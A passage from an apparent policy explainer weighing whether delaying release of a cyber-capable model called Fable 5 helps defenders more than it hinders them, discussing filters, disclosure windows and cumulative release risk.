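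### Whether a temporary delay is worth its cost

Withholding a model for even four months is worthwhile if doing so prevents more harm each month than it causes by keeping the model from defenders. Any flaw that someone repairs in that time stays repaired. Four months is longer than the 90 days that Anthropic's policy gives maintainers before the company publishes a flaw. The case for withholding is strongest for exploit writing, where the restricted model had a large lead, and most defenders rarely need to write exploits.

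The delay may instead mostly burden defenders. Honest security engineers regularly run into Anthropic's filters, which don't affect attackers who use open models. Small organisations with weak passwords and old software got access late, and the recent attacks exploited weaknesses common among them. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still have no known patch, so much of the time gained has not yet led to repairs.

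Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Its original rules for Fable 5 also allowed searches for flaws that other models could find. This reasoning implies that a developer should relax its filters task by task as *A* catches up with *R*.

Applying this rule too readily is risky because every public release raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in risk can add up, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged about gpt-oss. Fable 5's marginal risk looks small partly because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8. A developer or regulator could see the combined effect by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools that were public before April 2026.

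Each view could be right about a different kind of attacker. When Anthropic withholds a model, a criminal who guesses passwords can carry on almost as before, but a group that wants to break into a fully updated browser may need several more months.
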